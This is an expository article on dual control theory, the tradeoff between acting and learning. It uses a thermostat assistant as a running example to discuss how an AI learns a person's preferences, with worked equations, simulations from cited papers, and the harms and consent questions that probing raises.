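# Dual control and learning human preferences without harming people

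## What dual control is and how it applies to human preferences

Dual control is the branch of control theory that studies how to act on a system while still learning how it works. Control theory studies how to steer something, such as a rocket or a chemical plant, by measuring what it does and adjusting the next action. Usually the designer knows the equations that govern the system. In dual control, at least one number in those equations is unknown, and the controller can estimate it only from how the system responds to the controller's actions. An AI system that serves people is in a similar position when it does not know what they want. It can ask them, watch them or try things out, and all of these affect them.

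In a simple example, the controller is an assistant that sets the temperature of one room for one person. The preference parameter is the person's favourite temperature, which the assistant does not know. Every hour the assistant chooses a setting and then observes whether the person says it is chilly, reaches for a jumper, or does nothing. The cost of the hour is the person's discomfort, which for simplicity can be the number of degrees between the room's temperature and their favourite. The assistant's task is to keep the total cost low over a winter.

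Since the favourite temperature is unknown, the assistant keeps a probability distribution over its possible values, called its belief. Suppose the belief gives 19, 21 and 23 °C a probability of one third each. When the person reacts to a temperature, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate by the probability that someone with that favourite would have reacted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A reaction that is common among people who like 23 °C and rare among people who like 19 °C therefore shifts probability towards 23 °C. The assumed probability of each reaction, given the person's preferences, is called the response model. The assistant uses this model to interpret every reaction, so errors in the model can lead it to wrong conclusions about the person.

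### Two jobs for one controller

The term "dual control" comes from Alexander Feldbaum (1913–1969), a Soviet engineer who, according to his institute's biographical page *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, organised a laboratory there for "search and self-adjusting systems". In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) introduced the idea by comparing the problems of automatic control with those of communication theory. A radio receiver has to work with whatever signal arrives, whereas a controller's actions help determine what it can observe. The argument appeared in four parts, the last in early 1961. In *Dual control theory. II*, Feldbaum (1960) derived the optimal procedure in general form, first for a system without feedback and then for one with it.

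Dual control combines two jobs, action and investigation. Feldbaum's later summary, *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), described it as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with "directive ones" that bring the plant to the required state. Economists soon met the same problem. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, trace one line of that work to Prescott, who in 1972 studied the tradeoff between current performance and experimentation.

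The jobs conflict because the actions that teach the most are often not the ones that serve best. The lecture slides DTU Compute's *Dual adaptive controllers* (2025) call this the fundamental paradox of adaptive control: good control calls for small signals and good estimation for large ones. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, use about the smallest model in which the conflict appears. The controller applies an input $u$ and observes $y = \theta u + e$, where $\theta$ is unknown and $e$ is random noise with variance 1. In the room, $u$ could be the number of degrees by which the assistant turns up the heating, $\theta$ the relief that each extra degree brings this person, and $y$ the relief the person reports. If the belief about $\theta$ is a bell curve with variance $P$, then after one report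 the variance is

$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P}{1 + P u^2}.$$

If the variance $P$ starts at 1, leaving the heating alone keeps it at 1, a change of one degree halves it, and a change of three degrees cuts it to a tenth. The effect of a larger change is easier to distinguish from the noise in the person's report, but the change may make them miserable for an hour.

An action's ability to change the controller's future uncertainty is called the dual effect, and some problems lack it. If the person reported their favourite temperature equally accurately at every setting, the controller would learn the same amount from each one. It would then have no reason to probe, that is, to depart from what looks best now in order to learn. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, recounts that control theorists came to ask when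 probing has no benefit because they generally couldn't obtain the optimal dual controller.

### Three kinds of controller

Suppose the person has just said that they are cold, and the assistant knows only roughly how much a degree of heating helps them.

A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its best current estimate were true. If the estimate implies three degrees, it adds three degrees. It updates the estimate afterwards, but this learning is a by-product, which Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, calls "accidental" as opposed to "deliberate". Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that such controllers often overshoot badly at the start, when the estimate is still poor.

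A cautious controller averages the cost over every value of the unknown quantity that it considers possible. When the effect of a big step is uncertain, the controller takes a smaller one because the big step may land far from the target. It accounts for its current uncertainty but ignores what it could learn from acting. In bad cases, its steps are so small that it learns nothing, which engineers call turn-off.

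A dual controller takes into account discomfort in later hours as well as the current one, including how much better it will be able to choose once it has observed the reaction. It may therefore accept a worse setting tonight to find one that will be more comfortable until spring.

The dual controller is not always the boldest of the three, or in practice the best. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated seven versions of a two-step problem in which the effect of the action was uncertain, with 10,000 runs for each control they compared. In one version, the certainty-equivalent controller began with an action of size 5.30 and had an average cost of 17.18. The cautious controller began with 2.69 and had an average cost of 12.53. The best possible first action was 2.46, with a cost of 12.50, so caution alone achieved nearly all of the possible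 improvement. Their approximate dual controller did slightly worse than the cautious one, at 12.65. In six of the seven versions, the need for caution outweighed the benefit of probing. They attributed the cautious controller's good performance mainly to the short horizon, which seems right, because two steps leave little time to use what one learns. An assistant that will serve the same person for years has much more to gain from an early experiment, and so a much stronger incentive to run one.

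Exact dual control is rarely computable, because every possible action leads to a different spread of future beliefs, each with its own best next action. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes the usual workaround, in which the designer starts with a cautious controller and adds a term to its objective that reflects how good its estimates will be. When the controller is learning a person's preferences, this term in effect rewards it for experimenting on that person, and somebody has to decide how large the reward should be.

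### From the plant to the person

In *Theory of dual control*, Feldbaum (1961) applied the method to an automatic line as one of its first cases. The problem has a similar outline when a person takes the place of the machinery. The unknown is what the person wants, the observations are their answers and reactions, and any loss falls on them. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) describes a controller of this kind. It holds a belief about a simulated user's preferences, asks the user questions to reduce its uncertainty, and then moves the arm towards the objective it has inferred.

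In the classical problem, the controller usually knows the target but not how the plant (the system it controls) behaves, so it can at least measure how far it is from the target. When an assistant is learning a person's preferences, the target is unknown. The assistant can read the temperature to a tenth of a degree, but it can't directly measure how close that is to what the person wants. Its only evidence is the person's behaviour, which it needs a response model to interpret.

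The standard model assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Let $r(A)$ be how much the person values option $A$. Then the probability that they pick $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) derives the second form from the first, showing that only the difference in value matters. The general version, for any number of options, is called the Boltzmann model, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Developers use the same formula when they train language models on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. The rationality parameter, $\beta$, sets how consistent the person is. When $\beta$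 is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows without limit, the probability that they pick the better option approaches one.

The assistant now asks, "Would you rather have 20 or 22 °C?" The value of a temperature is minus its distance in degrees from the person's favourite, and $\beta = 1$. For someone whose favourite is 23 °C, the options have values of −3 and −1, a difference of 2, so they answer "22" with probability 0.88. Someone who likes 19 °C gives that answer with probability 0.12, and someone who likes 21 °C is indifferent and gives it with probability 0.50. If the person says "22", the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from a third each to 8 per cent for 19 °C, 33 per cent for 21 °C and 59 per cent for 23 °C.

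The assistant would have learned slightly more by asking about 18 or 24 °C, since the answer "24" raises the probability of 23 °C to 65 per cent. Merely asking about the wider range puts no extra burden on the person. But if the assistant has them sit in both temperatures and say which was better, a person who likes 21 °C spends both periods three degrees from comfort, rather than one degree in the narrower test.

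The figures depend heavily on $\beta$, which the assistant has to assume or estimate. If the person answers carelessly and $\beta$ is really 0.25, the reply "22" should raise the probability of 23 °C to only 41 per cent. An assistant that still assumes 1 will be overconfident, and its confidence will grow with repeated questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat $\beta$ as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of human feedback, and proposes altering it so that less reliable answers count for less.

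There is a reasonable case for the formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the Boltzmann model follows from assuming only that a person settles for "good enough", so that their choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. The case against it is that people's errors have more structure than that. The model implies that the odds of choosing 20 °C over 22 °C don't depend on the other options, but adding 18 °C to the list may well shift someone toward 20 °C because it is now in the middle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference about what people value needs richer models of their limited rationality. People also don't always know their own taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose estimate of what is good for them is wrong at first and improves over time, as might be true of someone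 who has just moved from Lagos to Oslo. Their early choices are a poorer guide than their later ones.

### What a plant cannot do

Even with a better response model, a person would still differ from a chemical plant in other ways, most obviously because a probe can hurt a person. Engineers have always taken the downside of probing into account. Tse writes that too much of it is "expensive", meaning that it raises the expected cost of running the system. But a plant does not suffer when it is probed, and engineers can often reset it. A person's life is a single ongoing trial. Klenske and Hennig point out that in such a trial the controller cannot hope to return to known states, so exploration needs careful control "to avoid disaster".

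Asking people what they prefer is gentler than trying things out, but each question takes time and attention. If an assistant asked about the heating every ten minutes, most people would probably prefer a slightly wrong temperature to the interruptions.

A person's preferences may also change. The simplest models treat the unknown as fixed. Tse's algorithm for linear systems lets it drift, but by a rule that doesn't depend on the controller's actions. With people, those actions may well affect the drift. Someone who spends a month at 23 °C because the assistant is testing that setting may come to find 21 °C cold, in which case the test has partly created the preference it was supposed to measure.

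Finally, a person can refuse by ignoring the question, switching the assistant off or leaving the room. The two-option formula above doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the person picks one of the options. A designer could add "no answer" as a third option and let the assistant draw inferences about the person from it. But a refusal is also a decision about what the assistant may do next, and treating it only as data misses this.

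### Three meanings of "without harm"

Learning people's preferences without harming them can mean at least three things, and a system may succeed in one sense while failing in another.

On the first meaning, harm is a cost to be weighed against benefits. Dual control was built on this view. Bar-Shalom and Tse weigh the benefit of probing against its cost and choose the compromise with the lowest total cost. This is often sensible. Most people would accept a chilly evening to avoid a winter of mild discomfort. But under this view, a large enough benefit can justify any harm. Suppose the right setting would save one degree of discomfort in each of 2,000 hours. It would then be worth keeping someone who likes 21 °C at 1 °C for two days, if that is what it takes to find the setting.

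The second meaning is a limit that the system must never cross. For example, the assistant never lets the room go below 16 °C. A harm limit like this bounds what the system may do to people while it learns, however much it expects to gain by exceeding it. Someone has to choose the number before the assistant knows whether the person in the room is a healthy adult or a frail one.

The third is the wrong of experimenting on someone without their consent. Suppose the assistant lowers the temperature by half a degree at night to see whether the sleeper stirs. The discomfort is close to nothing and the temperature is far from the limit, but many people would object on learning of it because they had not agreed to the experiment. The assistant doesn't need permission for every change to the heating, even though every setting teaches it something. When it picks the temperature it thinks best for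 the sleeper and happens to learn from the result, it is doing what the person wanted it for. Lowering the temperature by half a degree is probing because the assistant chose it for the sake of the information, against its own best judgement of what would be comfortable.

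## How one action can both serve a person and reveal what they want

A two-day version of the room-temperature problem is small enough to solve exactly. The solution shows how much comfort should be given up on the first day to make the second day better, and who bears the discomfort while the assistant learns.

### Two days with a thermostat

The calculation reuses the model $y = \theta u + e$ of Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, but $\theta$ is now the temperature change the person would like best, so $\theta = 2$ means they would like the room two degrees warmer than usual. The assistant's belief about $\theta$ has mean $m$ and variance $P$. Each day the assistant chooses a change $u$, and the person's discomfort is $(u - \theta)^2$, so a two-degree miss is four times as bad as a one-degree miss.

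The product $\theta u$ comes from the formula for discomfort. Compared with leaving the room alone, a change of $u$ reduces the person's discomfort by $\theta^2 - (u-\theta)^2 = 2\theta u - u^2$. If the person reports this reduction with some error, the assistant, which knows $u$, can add $u^2$ and halve the result to get $y$, which is $\theta u$ plus half the error. If the assistant changes nothing, there is no reduction to report and $y$ is pure noise.

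Suppose that $m = 0$ and $P = 4$. The assistant has no idea whether the person wants the room warmer or cooler, and its estimate is typically off by about two degrees. The expected discomfort of one day is $(u - m)^2 + P$, so a certainty-equivalent controller chooses $u = 0$. A cautious controller does too, because in this model the uncertainty adds the same amount, $P$, to the expected discomfort of every action. Neither learns anything on day one, so both choose $u = 0$ again on day two, and the expected total is 8.

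For a dual controller, day two counts as well. After the reaction, the variance falls to $P/(1+Pu^2)$. Day two is the last, so there is no further reason to experiment. The assistant sets the temperature to its new best estimate, and the expected discomfort is whatever variance remains. The expected total for both days is

$$u^2 + P + \frac{P}{1 + Pu^2}.$$

| Change on day one (degrees) | Expected discomfort, day one | Expected discomfort, day two | Total |
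|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 6.25 |
| 0.87 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 5.75 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 0.40 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 0.24 | 8.24 |

The minimum is at $u^2 = 1 - 1/P$, which for $P = 4$ gives a change of about 0.87 degrees. Warmer and cooler are equally good, since the assistant has no reason to prefer either. The probe adds 0.75 to day one's discomfort and reduces day two's by 3.

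Probing is worthwhile here only if $P$ is greater than 1, because a very small change adds $u^2$ to the first day's loss and lowers the remaining variance by about $P^2u^2$. If $P$ is below 1, the assistant should leave the heating alone and accept that it will learn nothing. If $P$ is just above 1, probing helps only a little. It reduces the total loss by $(P-1)^2/P$, which is 2.25 when $P = 4$ but only 0.17 when $P = 1.5$.

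The threshold depends on how long the assistant can use what it learns. Suppose it runs one experiment and then keeps the room at its new estimate for $N$ days. Probing is then worthwhile whenever $P$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the best experiment has $u^2 = \sqrt{N} - 1/P$. For $N = 100$ and $P = 4$, the best change is about 3.1 degrees.

These totals are averages over the assistant's belief, and the people it might be serving fare very differently. Suppose the assistant probes by turning the heating up 0.87 degrees. Someone who wanted the room two degrees warmer can expect a total discomfort of 2.3 over the two days, instead of 8. Someone who wanted it two degrees cooler can expect 9.2, so the probe leaves them worse off even after the assistant has learned from it. For someone who was already comfortable, the expected total rises from 0 to 1.5. If people's wishes are spread as the belief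 assumes, about 52 per cent of them lose from the probe. It still lowers average discomfort because discomfort is squared, so large gains for a few very badly served people outweigh many small losses.

### Planning over beliefs

The two-day calculation is a special case of dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem of many steps by starting with the last and working backwards. The state to plan over is the belief itself. In this model, the pair $(m, P)$ contains everything that past reactions have taught the assistant, so it can forget the individual reactions. Let $J_t(m,P)$ be the cost-to-go, meaning the lowest expected discomfort from day $t$ to the end. It satisfies the Bellman equation

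$$J_t(m,P) = \min_u \Big[(u-m)^2 + P + \mathbb{E}\,J_{t+1}(m',P')\Big],$$

with

$$P' = \frac{P}{1+Pu^2}, \qquad m' = m + \sqrt{P - P'}\;w,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the random number $w$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The first two terms are today's discomfort, and the last is the effect of today's action on every later day.

The assistant can't know in advance which way the reaction will move its estimate, or it would have moved the estimate already. But it knows how far the estimate is likely to move. The variance of that movement, $P - P'$, equals the uncertainty that the reaction removes.

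The equation gives much less probing when the assistant already has a reason to act. Suppose $P$ is still 4 but the best estimate is that the person wants two degrees more. A certainty-equivalent controller adds two degrees, and the person's reaction cuts the variance from 4 to 0.24 without any deliberate experiment. The best first action is about 2.1 degrees, and the extra tenth of a degree improves the two-day total by only about 0.01. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson found the same pattern over an unlimited horizon, in a numerical example where each step counts half as much as the one before. The optimal action departed noticeably from the estimate only where the variance was large and the mean was so close to zero that a certainty-equivalent controller would do almost nothing.

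### When the best estimate is good enough

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, used a precise definition of the dual effect to give the classic condition for certainty equivalence to be optimal. The control has no dual effect of second order if the variance of the controller's estimation error, given everything observed so far, doesn't depend on past actions. Higher orders concern finer features of the error's distribution. The thermostat has a second-order dual effect, since its error variance, $P/(1+Pu^2)$, changes with $u$.

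Their theorem covers systems whose state responds linearly to the controller's actions and whose costs are quadratic, even if the measurements are nonlinear. For these systems, certainty equivalence is optimal for every weighting of the costs if and only if the control has no second-order dual effect. The standard example of a system without this effect is a vehicle with a known response to its engine and a position sensor of constant accuracy. The controller can calculate how far each burst of the engine should move the vehicle and subtract that from the reading, so no manoeuvre makes the position easier to estimate than any other.

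The "if" half of the theorem holds, but Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found a mistake in the "only if" half. Bar-Shalom and Tse had ruled out the case where the action affects future uncertainty but the certainty-equivalent action is also the best one for learning. They argued that the certainty-equivalent action changes with the penalty on acting, whereas the best action for learning does not, so the two could not be the same for every penalty. This argument fails when the estimate is zero, because the certainty-equivalent action is then zero for any penalty.

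In the counterexample, a state starts at an unknown value drawn from a distribution centred on zero. The first measurement is always zero, so it reveals nothing, and the second reveals only whether the state is positive or negative. A first action of zero keeps the two signs equally likely, which makes the second measurement as informative as possible, while any other action would make the sign easier to predict. The action therefore has a dual effect, yet certainty equivalence is optimal.

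When a person only ever says "too warm" or "too cold", the assistant's best estimate of the temperature they want is the setting at which the two answers are equally likely. The setting that looks most comfortable is therefore also the most informative, so the assistant doesn't have to trade comfort for learning. Whether the two conflict depends on how people respond as well as on what the assistant is trying to achieve.

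Departing from the best estimate can even make learning worse. In one of Corva's examples, the noise in an observation has variance $1 + x^2$, where $x$ is the predicted state. If the variance before the observation is 2, staying at zero reduces it to 0.67, while moving two units away reduces it only to 1.43. The same may well be true of people if they judge small differences near their usual temperature better than differences between extremes.

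Derpich and Yüksel replaced the old condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. It requires that actions leave the uncertainty unaffected within a restricted class of policies, rather than for every possible sequence of actions. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson took another route and looked at the cost-to-go. Even if an action changes the assistant's uncertainty, the change matters only if it alters the expected cost of later days. For the thermostat model, they proved that a smooth cost-to-go $J$ is unaffected by learning, from every belief, exactly when

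$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial m^2}.$$

This is the heat equation, with $P$ in place of time. An observation lowers the variance and, by the same amount, spreads out the possible values of the new estimate. The left side measures what the assistant saves from the lower variance, and the right side measures what it loses from the spread. When the two sides are equal, learning has no net effect, and the best action for today is also the best overall.

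Equivalently, the condition holds when the expected future loss would be the same whether or not someone told the assistant the true value of $\theta$. It fails on day one of the two-day problem because an assistant that knew $\theta$ would expect no discomfort on day two, whereas one that learned nothing would expect a discomfort of $P$.

The condition is sufficient for certainty equivalence but not necessary. As Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample shows, the future cost can depend on the action and still be lowest at the certainty-equivalent action.

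### When information helps or hurts

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson illustrate their condition with a cost-to-go of the form

$$J(m,P) = m^2 + \lambda P,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of remaining uncertainty. Suppose an observation removes an amount $\eta$ of variance. The second term falls by $\lambda\eta$. The first rises by $\eta$ on average, because the new estimate will probably lie further from zero in one direction or the other. The expected future cost therefore changes by $(1-\lambda)\eta$. Information helps if $\lambda$ is above 1, makes no difference if $\lambda$ equals 1, and hurts if it is below 1.

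Changing $\lambda$ can have a large effect on the action. Suppose that $P = 4$ and the assistant's best estimate is that the person wants it one degree warmer. With $\lambda = 1$, the assistant adds exactly one degree. With $\lambda = 2$, it adds 1.33 degrees to get a more informative reaction. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it adds only 0.12 degrees to avoid learning more, and so gives up nearly all of the comfort it could have provided.

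A designer should be suspicious when information appears harmful. An assistant that will make the later decisions itself, and make them well, cannot expect to lose from information, since it could always ignore what it learned. But Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson allow $J$ to be any approximate cost-to-go, including one that no real decision problem would produce. So if information appears harmful, either the approximation is bad and $J$ should be corrected, or someone else will use the information in a way the person would not want, and avoiding it may be right.

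### Why the exact answer is out of reach

The two-day problem has a neat solution only because $m = 0$ and the second day is the last. For any other estimate, the best first action satisfies

$$(u - m)(1 + Pu^2)^2 = P^2u,$$

an equation of fifth degree in $u$, which in general has no solution by formula. Each further day adds another minimisation and another average over the estimates that the assistant might hold by then.

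Klenske and Hennig study a slightly more complex problem, in which the unknown is how strongly the system responds to the controller. Even with only two steps, the best second action is a complicated fraction involving the first action and the unknown, and its average cost has no closed form, so they estimated it by random sampling. With a target of zero, the resulting cost curve, like the thermostat's, had two minima, one on either side of zero.

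A computer can solve small cases by calculating the cost-to-go on a grid of beliefs. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson's example has a single unknown number, and they used 9,801 beliefs and 401 possible actions, or nearly four million combinations in every pass. They also simplified the estimate's random movement to a coin toss. With ten preference parameters, a bell-curve belief has ten means and 55 variances and covariances. A grid with only ten points for each of those 65 numbers would contain $10^{65}$ beliefs.

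*A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) compares dynamic programming on a grid with a method that treats time as continuous. The two methods had similar costs on problems with one or two dimensions. In three dimensions, dynamic programming had a cost of 43.0, against 35.3 for the continuous-time method, because its grid was too coarse. Dynamic programming could not run on some larger problems.

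*A Control Theory inspired Exploration Method for a Linear Bandit* (2025) proves that the designer can't avoid all this by building an estimator and a controller separately, at least for a kind of bandit problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. The last choice is easy, as it is in the thermostat problem, because the system takes the option that best matches its prediction. But the choice before it already affects how accurate that prediction will be, so the best way to choose depends on the estimator.

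### Explicit and implicit approximations

Engineers therefore use approximate methods, which they sort into two groups. Explicit methods, such as the workaround Wittenmark describes, simplify the problem until the dual effect disappears and then add a reward for learning. Implicit methods approximate the Bellman equation itself and still partly account for how the current action affects future uncertainty.

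For the thermostat, an explicit method could choose $u$ to minimise

$$(u-m)^2 + c\,\frac{P}{1+Pu^2},$$

where the designer sets the weight $c$. With $c = 0$, this is certainty equivalence. With $c = 1$, it is the exact solution for two days. In Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson's example, $c$ is $\lambda - 1$. For an assistant that makes one experiment and then keeps to its estimate for $N$ days, the right weight is $N$. The weight thus has a meaning that a designer can check: roughly, it is the number of days on which the knowledge will be useful. If someone has tuned it until the system "explores enough", it may imply a planning horizon that nobody would defend.

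*An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) describes a common refinement, in which the reward counts only uncertainty that matters for the task. An assistant that controls the heating doesn't need to learn what music the person likes. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) adds an exploration bonus to the control of linear systems with quadratic costs. The bonus directs exploration towards what is still uncertain, whereas the usual method of adding random noise to the actions explores in every direction, even where the controller already knows enough. The calculation remains about as simple as for an ordinary controller.

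Some methods derive the reward for learning from the objective itself. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) starts from the expected squared distance between a system's output and its unknown best operating point. This equals the squared distance from the estimated best point plus the uncertainty of that estimate. For the thermostat, if the uncertainty is what remains after the reaction, the sum is the formula above with $c = 1$. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight, but a weight of one suits only a single further day, so an assistant meant to serve someone all winter would probe too little.

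*Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* (2019) notes that implicit methods stay closer to the original problem but are usually harder to compute. The approximate dual controller that Bar-Shalom and Tse tested is an early example. Klenske and Hennig break it into three steps. The controller first plans a path as if its estimates were true. It then uses a quadratic approximation around that path to estimate the loss from future errors and how much future observations would reduce those errors. Finally, it repeats both calculations for many possible values of the current action and chooses the value with the lowest loss. In the 1976 version, the loss is the sum of a deterministic part, a part linked to caution and a part linked to probing, so the designer can see why the controller chose an action. A problem with 20 steps and six unknown parameters took about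 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, a mainframe of the period.

One of the seven cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated resembles the thermostat with $m = 0$. The controller's best estimate was that its actions had no effect, although they might have had a strong effect in either direction. The certainty-equivalent controller, the cautious one and two other learning methods all began by doing nothing, and their average cost was 24.10. The approximate dual controller began with an action of 2.40, and its average cost was 18.70. The best possible first action was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. The approximation achieved about five-sixths of the possible reduction in cost, but it probed more strongly than it should have. The extra probing matters little in a simulation, but a person would have to undergo it if the controller were experimenting on them.

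Modern implicit methods mostly build on model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In the standard form, the plan is a fixed list of actions that don't depend on what the controller later observes. *A dual-control effect preserving formulation for nonlinear output-feedback stochastic model predictive control* (2022) describes a controller that instead plans rules for responding to each measurement, and simplifies the problem by treating the effects of uncertainty as linear. The controller still favors actions that will make measurements more informative, because its plan includes a model of those measurements.

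### Planning for the worst case

All of these methods start from a belief, and a poor belief can make them probe too much or too little. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) replaces the belief with a set of possibilities and plans for the worst of them. It assumes we know how the system behaves without control but not how it responds to control, or possibly even the direction of that response. An imagined opponent chooses the disturbances and picks the true response from the set. For a single control input, and under certain conditions on the size of the response, Rantzer gives an explicit policy whose expected total cost never exceeds a fixed multiple of the total size of the disturbances.

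The policy keeps a running record of how well each possible response fits the data. Once the evidence for one response is strong enough compared with the evidence for its mirror image, the policy acts as if that response were the true one, which is called certainty equivalence. Until then, the direction of its input is partly random, but the input's mean-square size is the same as under certainty equivalence. With no evidence either way, the policy is equally likely to push in either direction. The odds shift as evidence accumulates, and at each point they make the worst-case bound the same whichever direction turns out to be right.

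The randomised phase resembles the thermostat's first day, when a change of 0.87 degrees was equally good in either direction and leaving the heating alone was worse than either. Rantzer's policy recommends something similar without assuming how likely each possibility is, which is useful when the assistant has never met the person. But the guarantee limits only the expected total over time, with no separate limit on any one push, so someone who was already too hot could still find the heating turned up to full strength.

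## How controllers fail when they trust their estimate or only fear their uncertainty

A controller can know exactly what a person wants and still serve them badly, because it does not know how strongly its actions work. Suppose the person has asked for 21 °C, the room is at 22 °C, and the assistant has to use a heater whose dial has no markings. Klenske and Hennig study about the simplest version of this problem. Let $x$ be the room's distance from the target and $u$ the number of turns the assistant gives the dial. One step later, the distance is

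$$x' = ax + bu + \text{noise},$$

where $a$ is the share of the distance that would remain without any action and $b$ is the effect of one turn. The assistant knows $a$ but not $b$, and its belief about $b$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $P$. If the aim is to bring $x'$ close to zero, and $U$ is the cost of acting, the certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers choose

$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\,m\,x}{U + m^2}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\,m\,x}{U + m^2 + P}.$$

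The only difference is the $P$ in the second denominator, which makes the action smaller when the assistant is less sure of $b$.

Take $a = 1$, $x = 1$, no cost of acting, and noise with variance 1. Let the belief about $b$ have mean 1 and variance 9. The best guess is then one degree per turn, but four degrees or minus two would not be very surprising.

| | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | No action |
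|---|---|---|---|
| Action | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Average next distance if $b$ is really 3 | −2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Expected squared distance after one step | 10 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Variance of $b$ afterwards | 0.9 | 8.26 | 9 |

The certainty-equivalent controller gives the dial a full turn. If $b$ is 3, it overshoots, and a room that was one degree too warm becomes two degrees too cold. Under the belief, the probability that $b$ is below 0 or above 2 is about 74 per cent, and for any such value a full turn leaves the room further from the target, on average, than no turn. The cautious controller avoids this, but it barely improves on doing nothing and learns almost nothing about the dial.

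The overshoot does provide useful information. If both controllers then make the best possible second move, the expected squared distance after it is about 2.0 for the one that began with a full turn and 2.8 for the cautious one. But the full turn made the expected squared distance after the first move 8.1 higher, so caution is much better over two steps. The best first action for two steps is about −0.2, twice the cautious one.

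### Turn-off and bursts

Caution does more damage when $b$ changes over time, as it might if the heater slowly clogs. The drift adds to the controller's uncertainty at every step, and observations must remove at least as much to keep it from growing. With $a = 1$ and no cost of acting, the observation that follows a cautious action removes less than $m^2x^2$ of variance, however large $P$ is, because the action shrinks as $P$ grows. In the example it removes 0.74. If $b$ drifts by a random amount with variance 1 at each step, the variance rises from 9 to 9.26, the next action is smaller, and the controller gradually stops acting.

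This is called turn-off. Klenske and Hennig cite Aoki (1967) for it, and Wittenmark (1971) wrote a report on it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. The bound $m^2x^2$ also implies that turn-off is to be expected when the estimated effect of acting is weak or the system is already near its target. Ritschel (2025), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, accordingly recommends cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, and advises against it for systems that vary over time.

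This quiet period can end abruptly. Suppose the variance of $b$ has grown to 100, the mean is still 1, and random disturbances have carried the room 20 degrees from its target. The cautious action is proportional to that distance, so the controller now turns the dial by 0.2. Because $b$ is so uncertain, even this small turn is informative enough to reduce the variance from 100 to 20. The estimate of $b$ typically moves by about nine, and the next turn of the dial is roughly eight to ten times as large as the last. The controller recovers, but only after the room has become unbearable. If the system drifts back towards its resting point by itself, as it does when $a$ is 0.5, the distance may never grow large enough to restart the learning.

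Bursts also happen to controllers that trust their estimates. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, works through a system that follows

$$y' = \theta y + d + u,$$

where the controller estimates $\theta$ but its model leaves out the constant $d$. In a house, $d$ could be the warmth of the sun through a window. Since the model has nowhere else to put this warmth, the estimator adds it to $\theta$. The system can then settle with its output exactly on target and its estimate wrong by $d$ divided by the target.

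Each deviation from this resting point is followed by one about $-d/\text{target}$ times as large. With Åström's settings and a target of 1, deviations die out when $d$ is 0.9. When $d$ is above about 0.95, they grow and the output starts to swing back and forth. Once the swings are large compared with $d$, the data bring the estimate back towards the true $\theta$. The swings then shrink, the estimator starts to absorb the sunlight again, and the cycle repeats.

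Random noise can produce bursts without any such omission. Åström considers the case where sensor noise gets into the controller's settings through its estimates. The error distribution then has a sharp peak and fat tails, so the system stays close to its target most of the time but occasionally strays very far from it. If the noise in the settings is strong enough, the variance of the error is infinite. A trial of a few weeks could easily miss these large errors and make the controller look good.

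Sternby (1978), in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator*, judged that the cautious controller seems to work well in many cases, with turn-off as its serious drawback. Caution also doesn't have to mean weak action. In *Cautious hierarchical switching control of stochastic linear systems*, Campi, Hespanha and Prandini let a supervisor choose among ready-made controllers by their average cost under the current belief. While the belief is spread out, the supervisor tends to pick a controller that copes with many possible systems, and it moves to more specialised ones as evidence accumulates. They prove that inputs and outputs stay bounded on average, provided the unknown parameters are constant and, for each possible system, the set contains at least one controller that can stabilise it.

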